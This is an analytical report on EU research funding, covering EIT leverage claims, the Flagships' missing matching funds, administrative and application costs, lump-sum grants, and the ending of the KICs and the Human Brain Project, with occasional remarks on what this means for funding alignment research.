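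2. This money went towards activities that cost €540 million, so other sources covered the remaining €80 million.
3. Partners reported complementary activities that cost €2,043 million.
4. Total costs were therefore €2,583 million.
5. The EIT's €460 million was about 18% of that total, well under the 25% ceiling.

Without the complementary activities, the ceiling would have been €135 million, a quarter of €540 million. To receive €460 million, the KICs had to report at least €1,300 million of complementary activities. They reported €743 million more than that, so the ceiling did not limit the EIT's spending over the five years as a whole.

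The EIT also cited the complementary activities as evidence of its success. In its 2013 annual report, it claimed a "leverage factor of 4" because more than 80% of the KICs' budget came from other sources. The claim depends heavily on which outside money one counts.

| Outside money counted, 2010–2014 | Amount | Per euro from the EIT |
|---|---|---|
| All complementary activities | €2,043 million | 4.4 |
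| Complementary activities, without those declared retroactively | €1,593 million | 3.5 |
| Only the money that helped pay for EIT-funded activities | €80 million | 0.17 |

The figure of 4.4 would measure additionality only if partners would have done none of this work without the EIT, which the auditors called unrealistic. Partners could declare the costs of work they had already finished, and they declared €450 million of such costs. For example, a partner could report an FP7 project that ran from 2010 to 2013 as complementary to an EIT activity in 2014, though the EIT cannot have caused the earlier project. The Commission accepted that such work could not count directly as leverage, but argued that EIT projects needed earlier research to build on. Almost all research builds on earlier work, and this does not make the earlier spending a contribution to the EIT projects.

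The figure of 3.5 leaves out this finished work but still includes work that partners would have done anyway. Some universities, for instance, reported the cost of teaching ordinary students who took the same courses as EIT students. The Commission replied that new students always add costs, such as tutorials and laboratory equipment. This would justify counting the cost of the EIT students, but the universities had counted the cost of the ordinary students. The European Court of Auditors examined every complementary activity above €2 million and concluded that most were not additional, and the KICs' managers agreed. If "most" means more than half of the money, the true leverage from complementary activities was below about 2.2.

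The figure of 0.17 is the most reliable sign that outside money went into the KICs' own projects, but it does not measure additionality either. It may overstate additionality because partners contributed mainly staff time and other non-cash resources, which they could have moved from similar work. It may also understate it because some complementary activities were probably a response to the EIT, and a KIC's projects may attract investment years later.

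Much of the outside money was also public. National and regional schemes paid for 23% of the complementary activities, and other EU programmes paid for 10%, or about €204 million. Adding that to the EIT's €460 million brings the EU's share of total costs to about 26%. The rule limited only the EIT's share, so money from one EU programme could count as funding attracted by another.

### How the rule distorted reporting

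In 2013 one partner reported a complementary activity worth €188 million and linked it to an EIT-funded innovation project worth €4.5 million, a ratio of about 42 to 1. A short document explained that the partner took part in many of the KIC's activities, including education and business creation. The European Court of Auditors found no convincing evidence that the two were clearly linked, and other partners were running the EIT-funded project.

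This entry was large enough to justify the EIT's entire grant to that KIC for the year. If the EIT pays the full cost of the activities it funds, each €3 of complementary work allows €1 of grant, so €188 million allows about €63 million. Complementary activities did unlock funding under the rule, but the Commission replied that it was too narrow to see them only that way, and that the EIT could accept an expensive one if it greatly advanced the KIC's mission.

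The EIT made such entries easy. It did not define complementary activities in its contracts until 2014, the fourth year of the KICs' operations, and even then the definition was vague. Guidance issued that year required a "clear link" to an EIT-funded activity and costs in proportion to that activity or to its expected impact. But the EIT had no system for checking proportionality and rejected no costs on that ground for 2010–2014. The uncertainty also hurt honest partners. One KIC complained in 2012 that some partners were under-declaring their contributions because nobody had told them what counted. If an auditor later rejected a cost, the EIT's contribution could fall.

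In 2015 the EIT tightened its definition of complementary activities and reviewed past claims for the first time. From 2016 it checked the link between these activities and EIT-funded work when a KIC submitted its plans, before any work began. The auditors wanted the EIT to remove complementary activities from the grant calculation, as in its original 2008 law, and measure leverage separately. They reasoned that the KICs would have carried out the EIT-funded activities with or without the rule, and that removing it would spare partners much of their reporting. The Commission accepted this recommendation.

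In 2010 the EIT tried to raise outside money more directly by announcing a foundation that would attract funding for work beyond its normal scope. The foundation never raised a significant amount and closed in 2014. The Commission pointed out that the foundation could not earn an income because it had no products or services to sell. The KICs could earn an income, but they earned almost nothing in their first five years.

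### The missing half of the Flagships

The Flagships depended even more openly on outside money, since governments and private funders were to pay half of each Flagship's planned €1 billion. The European Commission wrote in 2014 that it "expects" this half and that its own commitment would attract matching contributions, but no government was obliged to pay.

Frégnac and Laurent called the second half of the funding "entirely hypothetical" that September. By late 2015, others feared the Human Brain Project would never reach €1 billion, according to Scientific American (2015). Commission officials declined to comment but said confidence remained high. In a presentation to national funders, Amunts (2017) still described a €1 billion plan split equally between the Core Project and Partnering Projects.

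The Human Brain Project received €607 million in total, €406 million from the EU and €201 million from other sources. The project's *HBP at the Halfway Point* (2018) lists the EU grants: €54 million for the start-up phase, €89 million and €88 million for the next two phases, €25 million for computing infrastructure and €150 million then planned for the last phase.

| Human Brain Project | Planned | Received | Share of plan |
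|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €500 million | €406 million | 81% |
| Governments, partners and private funders | €500 million | €201 million | 40% |
| Total | €1,000 million | €607 million | 61% |

Partners and governments therefore accounted for about three quarters of the shortfall. The €201 million may even overstate their contribution. The Human Brain Project describes its total only as "including partner contributions", and the Commission had always expected the institutions in the Core Project to contribute some of their own resources, such as access to equipment. Some of the €201 million may be resources of this kind rather than new government money. But Carrozza and colleagues found national spending difficult to track, so the total may also omit national research that helped the project.

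### How Partnering Projects and FLAG-ERA worked

A team could attach its research to the Human Brain Project in two ways, according to *Partnering Projects* by Gentet, who represented these teams on one of the project's boards. It could apply directly, and the board would check the quality of the work and its fit with the project's topics. Or it could win a FLAG-ERA call, which automatically made it a candidate. Either way, the project's EU grants paid nothing towards the work.

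Direct applicants usually already had funding, so the Flagship was not the reason their research existed, though it might have influenced what they did next. By October 2016, the Graphene Flagship's Partnering Projects were worth about €23.5 million, and most of those that had joined outside the FLAG-ERA call were EU-funded.

The coordinated FLAG-ERA calls offered a better chance of attracting new money, because national agencies set aside funds for research on the Flagships' topics. A team normally needed members asking for money in three countries, or in two if a Core Project partner from another country joined at its own expense.

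The sums were small. The first call, in 2015, funded 19 projects with €13.5 million, including €3.6 million for six projects on the brain. The second had an indicative budget of €16 million, according to FLAG-ERA's *Statistics on Submissions and Outcome of Evaluation 1st Step* (2017). It attracted 69 initial proposals, 17 of them for the Human Brain Project. It eventually funded 23 projects across both Flagships with €14.2 million, according to *The Flagship ERA-NET* on CORDIS, the Commission's research database. Together the two calls provided €27.7 million, less than 3% of the €1 billion that the two Flagships expected from governments and partners. The Commission co-funded the second call, so not all of this was national money. FLAG-ERA held further calls in 2019 and 2021, but they would have had to be far larger to close the gap.

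Money in an attached project helps a Flagship only if the two teams work together. Neouze (2021), in *Best practices and recommendations about the integration of nationally and regionally funded research*, compared outside reviewers' verdicts on projects from the 2015 call with those projects' links to the Flagships. All the graphene projects that reviewers called outstanding had worked with the Core Project, and the few disappointing ones had not. One of the two outstanding brain projects had collaborated actively, and the only weak one had not collaborated at all. The numbers are very small, and good teams may find it easier to attract collaborators, but the comparison suggests that some attached projects were part of a Flagship in name only.

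Paperwork discouraged closer ties. The Human Brain Project first expected every institution in a Partnering Project to become an associated member, including those that had no contact with it. This was difficult for large teams, so the project later required only the coordinator to join and sign a memorandum. By the end, it had 76 Partnering Projects but only 33 associated organisations from outside its own membership. The simpler rule partly explains this difference, but the gap also suggests that institutions already in the Core Project led many Partnering Projects, which limited how much new capacity those projects could bring.

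### Why national funders held back

National agencies had little to lose by waiting. The Commission paid for the Core Project whether or not they contributed, and their researchers could read the results regardless. An extra €1 million from a government bought €1 million of research but did not bring in any more EU money. Each agency could also hope that the others would pay.

The agencies had little say in what they were supposed to finance. Science Europe's *On FET Flagships* (2016), a policy brief from an association of national research organisations, acknowledged that countries had contributed less than expected, which had caused delays and left the Flagships with fewer people and less money. The brief recommended that the agencies help select and govern the Flagships and monitor the Core and Partnering Projects jointly with the Commission. An association of funders has an interest in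 giving funders more power. Carrozza and colleagues similarly advised securing the commitment of national authorities before choosing topics, but two members of their panel ran national innovation agencies, in Sweden and the UK.

The Commission also published its detailed model late, almost a year after the Flagships began, and the Flagships did not settle the rules for joining until 2015. The first FLAG-ERA projects joined in April 2016, two and a half years into a ten-year programme. By then, national agencies had committed much of their money elsewhere.

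The dispute over the Human Brain Project's leadership made the shortfall in matching money worse, but it can't be the main explanation, because the Graphene Flagship had no such dispute and was also far from attracting €500 million. In the 2017 call, agencies from 17 countries offered money for graphene research and agencies from only 13 did so for brain research, according to FLAG-ERA. Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Poland funded only the graphene topics. Germany had plenty of neuroscientists, many of them in the project, so a lack of applicants doesn't explain why it didn't fund the brain topics. Its ministries may have preferred to support brain research through their own programmes.

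The EIT required outside money as a condition of its grants but barely checked it, so partners reported a great deal of spending they would have done anyway. The Commission checked the Flagships' Partnering Projects more carefully, but its own payments did not depend on them, so most of the matching money never came.

### When matching works

The European Innovation Partnerships avoided both problems by having no grants to match. Most of Aho and colleagues' interviewees liked this arrangement. Without grants, organisations don't join just for the money, argue over shares or have to prove what they spent. But the ageing partnership put in no research money of its own, so the EIT's method of calculating leverage would have given an infinite figure for its €1 billion of pledges. Working without money suits a programme meant only to coordinate what organisations already do. It can't pay for research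 that nobody would fund alone, which is the main reason to pool money.

Matching is most credible when the partner pays in cash, commits the money before the work begins and spends it on the same activity as the programme. These conditions stop a university from counting a course it already teaches as its contribution, a company from counting a project it has already finished, and anyone from attaching €188 million of other work to a €4.5 million project. They would have cut the EIT's leverage to 0.17 or less.

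The funder's payment should also depend on the match. Suppose an international fund promises to add €1 for every €1 that a government pays into a joint call, up to €10 million. A government that pays €10 million gets €20 million of research, and it loses the fund's €10 million if it pays nothing. National agencies faced no such loss in the Flagships. This does not guarantee extra research spending, because the government could take its €10 million from a similar national programme. The fund could compare national spending on the subject before and after, but budgets change for many other reasons.

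Strict matching can be difficult for small companies and universities, which often have little spare cash, and a poor country may have to refuse an offer that a rich one can accept. Contributions in kind can also be useful. Computing time from a member institution could be worth as much as money to the Human Brain Project, which needed supercomputers. A funder can accept such contributions if it would otherwise have had to buy them and agrees on their value in advance. Agreeing on the value would matter for alignment research if AI companies offered computing time or access to their models, since a company could value either at its list price even if providing it cost much less.

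Matching works worst for research whose benefits spread widely, because no single partner gains enough to pay for it. A company will help pay for a battery it can sell, but has less reason to pay for a safety test that its competitors can use for free. If a funder requires private matching for such research, it will end up favouring projects with commercial value. Governments may still match each other's contributions, since each gains from research that the others help pay for, but the funder should be ready to cover the full cost of the research.

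## What administration costs

EU research money came with other administrative work besides reporting complementary activities. Researchers write proposals, wait for contracts, account for their spending and answer auditors. Funders publish their own administrative spending, but most of the work falls on applicants and grant holders.

The European Commission has tried to estimate the whole bill for Horizon Europe. By the end of 2024 it had committed €56.6 billion to research and innovation, and it estimated these administrative costs:

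| Who does the work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| EU institutions | €3.3 billion |
| Applicants, successful or not | €1.9–2.8 billion |
| Grant holders, over the life of their projects | €4.8–6.5 billion |

The EU institutions' own costs make up between a quarter and a third of the total cost of administration. The official figure for administration, 4% of spending, counts only part of the institutions' costs. The law caps that figure at 5%, which gives the Commission a reason to keep its own staff small but a much weaker reason to limit the costs that fall on everyone else.

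The grant holders' figure is the least certain. It comes from a survey and includes work that any well-run project would need. Grants also reimburse these costs, so the costs come out of the research money. For Horizon 2020, the Commission estimated the same costs at €135–215 million, less than a twentieth of the grant holders' figure. It thinks better data and differently worded questions explain most of the gap.

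### Applying

The Commission used answers from more than 17,000 applicants about how long their proposals had taken. The typical coordinator of a consortium spent 36 to 45 working days, and the typical partner 16 to 25. People who applied alone needed about as long as coordinators. Coordinators who won funding had usually spent more time than those who lost, which discourages applicants from spending less time on proposals.

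What matters most is how much work it takes to award one grant. Suppose a proposal costs c to prepare, a share s of proposals succeeds, and the average grant is g. The funder receives 1/s proposals for every grant, so applicants spend c/s per grant. Their spending as a share of the money awarded is:

c / (s × g)

The European Commission estimates that a Horizon Europe proposal costs applicants €21,000 to €32,000 to prepare. *Align, Act, Accelerate* (2024), a Commission report by 15 independent experts, puts the success rate at 17.3% and the average grant at €2.9 million. Applicants therefore submit nearly six proposals for each grant awarded and spend €121,000 to €185,000 on them, or 4% to 6% of the grant. The Commission's own estimate is 3.4% to 5%, probably because it divides by all the money committed so far, some of which was not awarded through these competitions.

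| | Cost of one proposal (c) | Success rate (s) | Average grant (g) | Application cost as a share of money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020 | €18,000–37,000 | 11.9% | €1.8 million | 8–17% |
| Horizon Europe, all grants | €21,000–32,000 | 17.3% | €2.9 million | 4–6% |
| Horizon Europe, consortium of 11 | €68,000–102,000 | 17.3% (assumed) | €4.2 million | 9–14% |

The Commission warns against comparing its estimates for the two programmes because the older estimate was not robust. But the success rate and the average grant come from records, and both rose. Together, those increases would have more than halved the ratio of proposal costs to grant money, even if the cost of writing a proposal had not changed.

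The last row is a rough calculation for a collaborative project of average size. It counts the time of one coordinator and ten partners at about €345 a day, the rate implied by the Commission's other estimates. On these assumptions, consortia cost about twice as much per euro awarded as the programme average, which includes many people who apply alone. Most of the cost is the partners' time. If a consortium grows from 10 members to 25, the coordinator spends about 10 more days on the proposal, and the 15 new partners together spend at least 240 days.

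Small grants can be even less efficient. Suppose a fund gives €200,000 to one applicant in ten, and each applicant spends 15 days, worth about €5,000, on a proposal. Together, the applicants then spend 25 cents for every euro awarded. In a small field such as alignment research, those days would come from the few people the fund wants to do the research.

Some of this effort is useful, because writing a proposal forces a team to plan. In the Commission's survey, 60% of applicants thought the effort proportionate to the complexity of the project. But only a third thought it proportionate to their chances of winning, and 44% thought it disproportionate. *Horizon Europe* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the evaluation, reports that nearly seven in ten high-quality proposals went unfunded because the money ran out.

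Consultants add to the cost. Their median fee for a consortium's proposal is €7,500, and the expert group noted that some applicants pay consultants up to 12% of the grant if they win. The group's claim that consultants caused an explosion in costs looks exaggerated, because the Commission found that applicants wrote at least 74% of the proposals above the quality threshold without outside consultants.

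The expert group also thinks AI could make applying and reviewing much more efficient. AI can make each proposal cheaper, but that may attract more applicants. If c halves and twice as many people apply for the same money, s also halves and the ratio doesn't change. Two-stage calls are a safer way to save, because applicants first submit a short summary and only the most promising write a full proposal. The Commission planned 29 such calls in its main programme for 2025.

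### Waiting for the contract and the money

Horizon Europe applicants wait an average of 240 days between the deadline for proposals and a signed grant. That is just within the 245-day target but well above Horizon 2020's average of 187 days. Some grant holders complained that their project or consortium was out of date by the time they received a decision or their first payment.

KIC partners had a harder time, because they went through the whole cycle every year. For work in 2015, the calendar described by the European Court of Auditors ran roughly like this:

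1. By the end of June 2014, partners had to choose and cost the activities they wanted to carry out in 2015.
2. By the end of September, each KIC had to send its draft plan to the EIT.
3. In December, the EIT's board divided up the part of the money for which the KICs competed.
4. In January 2015, the year's work began without a contract.
5. In June, the EIT signed the grant agreements. It then had 30 days to pay an advance of up to half the money.
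6. In the second half of 2016, it was due to pay the rest.

The June signature was unusually late, but between 2011 and 2014 the EIT signed three months into the year on average. Suppose a partner planned to spend €1 million evenly over 2015. By June it would have spent nearly €500,000 with no legal guarantee of getting it back. The advance would then cover that spending, but the partner would have to fund the other €500,000 itself until the EIT refunded it well into the following year.

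A large university can usually wait that long, but a small company may not survive the delay. All the KIC partners the auditors interviewed said the payment cycle did not suit small and medium-sized companies. This may be one reason such companies received so little of the EIT's money. Some partners refused to commit staff or equipment until they had a signed agreement, so the delays held up research as well as payments.

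One-year grants were also a poor fit for the work. A master's programme takes two years and a doctorate about four, so universities admitted students without knowing whether they would have the money to fund their places to the end. Some KICs promised to fund longer projects to completion if they passed an interim review. But the EIT had committed only one year's money, so the partners carried the risk. Every partner the auditors visited called the annual cycle a major handicap.

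The EIT had some reason to be cautious about promising money years ahead, because it did not control its own budget. EU lawmakers cut its planned funding for 2014–2020 by 12% to help pay for a new investment fund, and its budget for 2016 by as much as 15%. But other EU programmes, including the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for training researchers, signed multi-year grants under the same annual budgets. The auditors recommended longer agreements, signed before the work starts. The EIT has since moved in that direction, and the European Commission describes an agreement with InnoEnergy that ran from 2023 to 2025.

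### Reporting and audit

The EIT copied most of its procedures from traditional EU research programmes, although no law required it to. Those programmes fund single projects, whereas the EIT funded a whole portfolio of courses, research and business support through each KIC. One of the copied rules required any partner that claimed more than €325,000 to have an independent auditor certify its costs. This threshold exempts most small participants in a single project, but a KIC partner with several activities could easily exceed it.

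EIT finance staff examined the claims after they were certified, and a private audit firm visited a sample of partners after the final payment. The Court of Auditors checked the EIT's accounts every year. Several partners complained that they had to supply the same information more than once. In 2015, partners also had to obtain certificates for five years of complementary activities, which existed mainly to satisfy the limit on the EIT's share of costs.

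The certificates are cheap, typically about €4,500 each in Horizon Europe, where the threshold is now €430,000. The staff time that researchers and finance offices spend preparing the evidence costs more, but it doesn't appear on any invoice.

The EIT had good reason to check claims. The Court of Auditors found a material level of error in the EIT's transactions for 2012 and 2013 and qualified its opinion for those years, but not for 2014. An error here means a payment that broke the rules, not necessarily fraud or wasted research. But the auditors also thought the EIT could check more efficiently, and suggested fixed payments, a higher threshold for certificates, and a separate threshold for each activity. More paperwork does not always improve control, either. The EIT accepted the doubtful €188 million complementary activity even with all these layers in place.

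### The Flagships' low management costs

The Flagships appeared to spend very little on management. Carrozza and colleagues, using data from the support project TAIPI, report that management took about €3.5 million of a €75 million budget, or 4.7%, in the start-up phase. At the Graphene Flagship the share was only 1.5%, below the typical figure for FP7 projects. They present the 4.7% as a figure for the Flagships together, but €75 million looks too small for a combined budget, because the Human Brain Project alone received €54 million from the EU in that phase. The 4.7% may therefore describe only one Flagship.

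Even if the 1.5% is accurate, it covers only the money the consortium labelled as management. It leaves out the hours that more than 100 partners each spent on their own reports, the time spent on proposals, and the Commission's staff. In Horizon Europe, administration takes a reported 6% to 10% of the typical consortium project's budget. If the Graphene Flagship's partners were similar, the real figure was four to seven times the official one.

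A low management share may also mean that a consortium is undermanaged. Spending more on coordination might keep teams from duplicating work or ignoring each other, which was a recurring problem in the Human Brain Project. The panel itself doubted that management's share of costs was a satisfactory measure of efficiency.

Participants complained most about the two-year funding cycle, which the Graphene Flagship's representatives described as a "constant bidding process". The bidding probably took a modest amount of working time. In Horizon Europe consortia with more than 30 members, the typical partner spends 6 to 15 days on a proposal. For 100 partners, that comes to 600 to 1,500 days, or roughly €200,000 to €500,000. This is well under 1% of the €89 million at stake, mainly because the Flagships had no competitors for the money. The total was probably higher, because partners also had to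 negotiate their shares.

The larger problem was that the funding cycle hindered the work. Flagship leaders spent much of their time preparing the next proposal, and equal yearly payments made it hard to save for major equipment. The Commission also applied reporting rules designed for small projects, which the panel considered excessive for the sums individual partners received. The panel recommended a longer cycle with interim checks on whether the work was still worth funding.

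The KICs reported much higher overheads than the Flagships, partly because they counted more costs as overhead. InnoEnergy's running costs, which include its headquarters and local centres, fell from 19.7% of its budget in 2014 to 9.1% in 2020. The Commission gives an average of 10.8% for 2014–2022, but this includes an implausible €0.9 million for 2021, when the costs in every other year were above €10 million. Without 2021, the average is 12%, which is also the EIT's limit on what it will pay towards a mature KIC's administration.

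The Commission's evaluators argued that only the headquarters should count as administration, because the local centres do the KIC's actual work. Their argument is reasonable, but the change would make InnoEnergy look more efficient without saving any money. Overhead figures from two programmes are comparable only if both programmes count the same things as overhead.

### Too few staff

Funders can also spend too little on administration. The EIT had only one project officer for each KIC, though the auditors' comparison with FP7 exaggerated the shortage by counting the partners' own spending.

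A fairer comparison uses only the EIT's own money. In 2016, it expected to have as little as €285 million for five KICs. It had five project officers and three others who worked across the KICs on education, innovation and entrepreneurship. That is about €36 million for each of the eight, still roughly two to three times the €12.5–20.4 million per FP7 staff member. The comparison is rough because FP7's staff count may include people other than project officers.

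The staff shortage probably added to everyone else's paperwork. An officer who knows a project well can judge its progress from a short report and a visit, but one who oversees dozens of activities, some in unfamiliar fields, has to rely on forms, certificates and outside experts. Several of the EIT's vacant posts were in the unit that assessed the KICs' technical and financial reports. The auditors found that the EIT concentrated on compliance with the rules and on spending its budget, although it presented itself as an investor that cared about impact.

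Ten more officers at, say, €100,000 a year each would have cost the EIT €1 million, or about 0.35% of its 2016 budget. They would not have had to save the partners much time to cover that. But the cost would have appeared in the EIT's accounts and the savings would have been spread over hundreds of partners, so the EIT would have looked less efficient.

### Lump-sum grants and other simplifications

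A conventional EU grant refunds costs that the project can prove. A lump-sum grant pays a fixed amount, agreed in advance, for completed parts of the work, so participants don't have to report their costs to the Commission. By January 2025, the Commission had signed 1,582 lump-sum grants under Horizon Europe, worth €3.03 billion. Nearly half were small follow-on grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers.

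The Commission's surveys suggest that a lump sum saves each consortium member six to eight days of work per reporting period. For a typical grant, that is worth €33,200 to €44,200, or 1.4% to 1.8% of its value. The Commission estimates the total saving so far at €49.8–63.4 million, though the components it lists add up to about €43–54 million. Most recipients said they had stopped doing at least some of their old financial tasks.

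These savings are modest and well below what applicants spend on proposals, which lump sums do not reduce. Applicants may even have slightly more to do, because they must submit a detailed budget table in the Commission's format, though the Commission considers the extra work negligible. Some larger organisations also worry about the financial risk if part of the work is not finished.

So far that risk looks small. In completed lump-sum projects, the Commission has reduced grants by less than 1%. This could be because almost all projects finished their work or because the Commission rarely refuses to pay. Recipients liked lump sums most for grants of up to €10 million and consortia of up to 20 participants, so their experience is weak evidence of how a lump sum would work for something as large as a Flagship.

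Other simplifications have had mixed results. The Commission now reserves full ethics reviews for projects that raise serious or complex questions. Of the funded projects that went through an ethics assessment, it cleared 91% without conditions, compared with 44% under Horizon 2020. It also cut the number of European Partnerships from 120 to 49, but the total is rising to 60. Overall, 28% of grant holders thought projects were simpler to manage than under Horizon 2020, 9% thought they were less simple, and about 40% noticed no difference.

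### Trust and control in the next programme

The 2024 expert group recommended a much bigger change: a system that would "trust first/evaluate later", with less scrutiny of proposals, broader calls and more attention to results. It also wanted the Commission to end or merge weak programmes, and named the EIT as one of them. It asked for a thorough assessment of lump sums because many institutions had criticised them.

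The Commission has been quicker to adopt lump sums, and intended them to cover more than 35% of its main programme's budget in 2025 and at least half by 2027. Under its €175 billion proposal for the next Framework Programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, the Commission would normally fund projects through fixed payments of various kinds and refund actual costs only in limited cases.

The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) accepts that lump sums may reduce paperwork and shift attention to results, but warns that they do not suit every project. In early-stage research, it is hard to tie payments to milestones because nobody knows what the research will find. The Court wrote in 2006 that lump sums suited clearly defined work but would cause trouble if the work was late, incomplete or replaced by something else. Yet a research team that replaces a failing approach with a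 better one may be doing what the funder should want. This would matter for alignment research, much of which is exploratory.

The auditors also consider research particularly prone to overcompensation (Euronews, 2026). A conventional grant refunds only what a team spends, but a lump sum lets a team that overestimated its costs keep the difference. The funder therefore has to check the budget more carefully before signing a lump-sum grant.

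The European Court of Auditors still regards research spending as high-risk, and says error rates have remained high despite earlier simplifications. Its *Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases* gives an estimated error of 3.6% for all EU spending in 2024. According to Ufuk Avrupa's *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report 2024 financial year*, the auditors want the Commission to use more lump sums and tighten its controls.

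Lump sums will almost certainly reduce the number of errors, because projects will have no cost reports to get wrong. A lower error rate would therefore not show that the money was better spent. To find that out, the Commission would need people who understand the research to judge whether the promised work was done well. The EIT had too few such people, so its partners filled in forms while it paid for work that had missed its objectives. A "trust first" system would need them even more, because it removes many of the early checks and relies mainly on judging the work later.

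## Changing course and ending

Expert judges are of little use to a programme that can't act on their findings. When research goes badly, a funder can cut the weak part, redirect the whole programme or close it, and each option is difficult for different reasons.

### Cutting a weak part

Before 2015, poor results hardly affected what the EIT paid. Climate-KIC, for example, fully met only eight of the 18 objectives in its plan for 2013, but the European Court of Auditors found that the EIT paid the final grant anyway.

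The EIT refunded the costs of agreed activities, so partners that had done the work and kept the receipts had a strong claim to the money even if little came of it. The EIT also focused closely on spending its whole budget, which gave it another reason not to refuse claims. But if it had withheld money for missed objectives, Climate-KIC would probably have chosen easier ones, since it had set the 18 objectives in its own plan.

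The competition for 40% of the KICs' 2015 money changed this only slightly. Past results, mainly from 2013, made up about half of the score, so they influenced about 20% of the total grant. Suppose a KIC would normally receive €60 million, and its past results were a quarter worse than its rivals'. If funding were proportional to scores, the KIC would lose a quarter of €12 million, or €3 million, which is 5% of its grant, two years after the poor results.

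The competition also gave the KICs a reason not to help each other, since there were only three and each competed with the other two. The energy and climate KICs had some scientific topics in common, but the auditors found no concrete results from collaboration between KICs in 2010–2014.

When a part of the Human Brain Project was weak, the project tended to start something new alongside it instead of closing it. By the end it had three platforms for hospital data, including the first, the Medical Informatics Platform, which it kept running although few people used it. There was a case for keeping it, because its builders had spent years working out how to analyse patient data legally across borders. But the project was then maintaining three systems with overlapping purposes.

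Smaller awards make cuts easier. The Commission wants the European Innovation Council, which mainly funds risky technology projects and young companies, to fund high-risk projects in stages from 2028 and stop those that do not deliver. According to SwissCore's *EIC set to receive a bigger cheque as of 2028*, the idea comes from the American defence research agency DARPA. The Council's programme managers would assess projects and could recommend ending them. Stopping one project out of hundreds does not threaten the rest of the programme. A Flagship's leaders, however, needed their partners to agree to the next funding proposal, including any partners they might want to cut.

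### Redirecting a whole programme

No ten-year plan can anticipate everything. The Human Brain Project's proposal did not mention AI, which became one of its research areas. The project originally wanted its neuromorphic computers mainly for modelling parts of the brain, but as industrial AI grew, interest shifted to whether such chips could run AI using less energy. The method for planning epilepsy surgery came out of simulating individual patients' brains, an advance that Pipa and colleagues called "unforeseen but pivotal".

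The panel credited these changes to flexible management. The project's leaders set the overall direction, research groups could adapt quickly, and open calls brought in outsiders. The panel thought other large projects in fast-moving fields could copy this approach. It acknowledged that some people outside the project saw a lack of focus, consistency and structure.

Both views have some support. The epilepsy models grew out of The Virtual Brain, simulation software that the project had been developing from its early years and that the partners already shared. The AI research required new combinations of disciplines, and the teams split into small groups with little in common. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a large programme changes direction more successfully when the new work uses its existing tools.

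Flexibility also makes a programme harder to evaluate, because a project that can redefine its goals can nearly always meet them. The 2024 panel treated the infrastructure as the project's specific objective, although it had become the main product only after the 2015 reform. A funder could allow such changes but keep a public list of abandoned goals and the reasons for dropping them, and ask evaluators to cover those goals too.

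The panel also praised the Flagship model for being agile enough to let the project restructure itself. But in 2014 the problem was partly that its leaders could redirect it too easily. Three people dropped cognitive neuroscience within weeks, and it took an open letter, a mediation and about a year to bring it back. A programme needs to be able to change its plans, but the people who change them should have to persuade someone who doesn't work for them. This matters particularly in alignment research, where new AI systems can make a research plan out of date within months.

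### The first KICs after 15 years

The EIT tried to make it easier to end KICs by setting a time limit. Under its founding law, a KIC would normally last seven to 15 years. The same law required KICs to develop strategies for financial sustainability, which conflicted with the expectation that they would close. In 2015 the EIT resolved the contradiction by telling the KICs that its funding would in principle stop after 15 years at most, but that they should continue without it.

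At the time this looked unlikely. Between 2010 and 2014, only one of the three KICs declared any income of its own, €400,000. That was less than €1 for every €1,000 of the €460 million the EIT had given the KICs. The managers of all three told the auditors that independence after 15 years was unlikely, and two thirds of the partners the auditors surveyed agreed. The foundation that was supposed to raise outside money had already closed in 2014.

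The EIT then adopted a timetable for withdrawing its funding. It could pay up to the full cost of an activity in a KIC's first ten years, but its maximum share would gradually fall to 10% in year 15. Climate-KIC received €720 million from the EIT for 2010–2024, according to the Council of the EU, an average of €48 million a year. Its final grant was €20.2 million for two years, Agence Europe reported, or about €10 million a year. Climate-KIC planned to replace the money by selling its help to cities and regions that wanted to cut emissions, its chief executive explained in Science|Business' *EIT Climate-KIC to become financially sustainable by end of 2024*.

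In November 2023 a review concluded that all three KICs had become financially sustainable. The EIT's board called this a "proofpoint for its model", according to the EIT (2026). The KICs outlasted their partnership agreements, which their own managers had not expected. In 2025 they gave up their old branding, and EIT Climate-KIC became Climate KIC.

The review is weaker evidence for the model than the board suggested. Outside experts took part, but the EIT ran the process and had a strong interest in the result. A KIC can also be independent of the EIT and still rely on taxpayers, since money from cities and regions is also public. The EIT describes the three KICs as service providers for EU policy priorities.

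In 2024 the EIT signed a memorandum of cooperation with each KIC that allows some further funding for education and regional innovation, which are hard to finance commercially. Its board had decided the duration, structure and content of these memoranda in July 2023, four months before the review ended (EIT, 2024). Science|Business reported that the news would relieve many people who had feared cuts to these activities.

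This is a sensible use of public money, but it shows a flaw in the original plan. The EIT was meant to connect education with research and business, and education proved to be one of the parts least able to pay for itself. A KIC under pressure to earn money will put more effort into services that customers buy, which may not be the ones the EU created it to provide. Surviving without the grant therefore doesn't show that a KIC has fulfilled its purpose.

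One clear advantage of the time limit was that nobody had to prove a KIC had failed before cutting its funding. But the limit treats good and bad KICs alike. All three ran for the full 15 years, including Climate-KIC, which had missed several of its early objectives.

### Why early closure is rare

Closing a programme early gets harder as it grows. Climate-KIC started in 2010 with 24 partners and had 209 by the end of 2014, and the energy KIC grew from 27 to 242. Many of these partners received little money, but each had some reason to defend the scheme. The people who would benefit if the money were spent elsewhere usually don't know they would, because nobody has awarded it yet.

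Closing a programme also does harm. In a public consultation that the European Commission reported in 2025, nearly half of respondents said their project would not have gone ahead without Horizon Europe. Respondents who want the programme to continue have an incentive to say this, but in some fields it is probably true. For example, most member states have no civil security research programme of their own, so civil security researchers in those countries would have nowhere else to apply. A funder that wants to be able to close a programme should therefore avoid becoming the only source of money for its field, or at least give researchers a few years' notice.

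### What replaced the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project ended on schedule in 2023, but the Commission kept funding its main product, the EBRAINS platform. In January 2024 it launched EBRAINS 2.0, a €38 million project to develop the platform's services until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with about €41 million a year for the Human Brain Project, which received €406 million from the EU over ten years. A lower budget is reasonable, since maintaining shared tools costs less than maintaining them and funding research as well.

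CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, the project's report on its first 18 months, lists expanded brain atlases, a working platform for brain scans, 12 models ready for researchers to run and more than 100 user guides. The project also introduced a new system of usage metrics, which could be as useful as the new tools if it distinguishes researchers who return regularly from those who logged in once.

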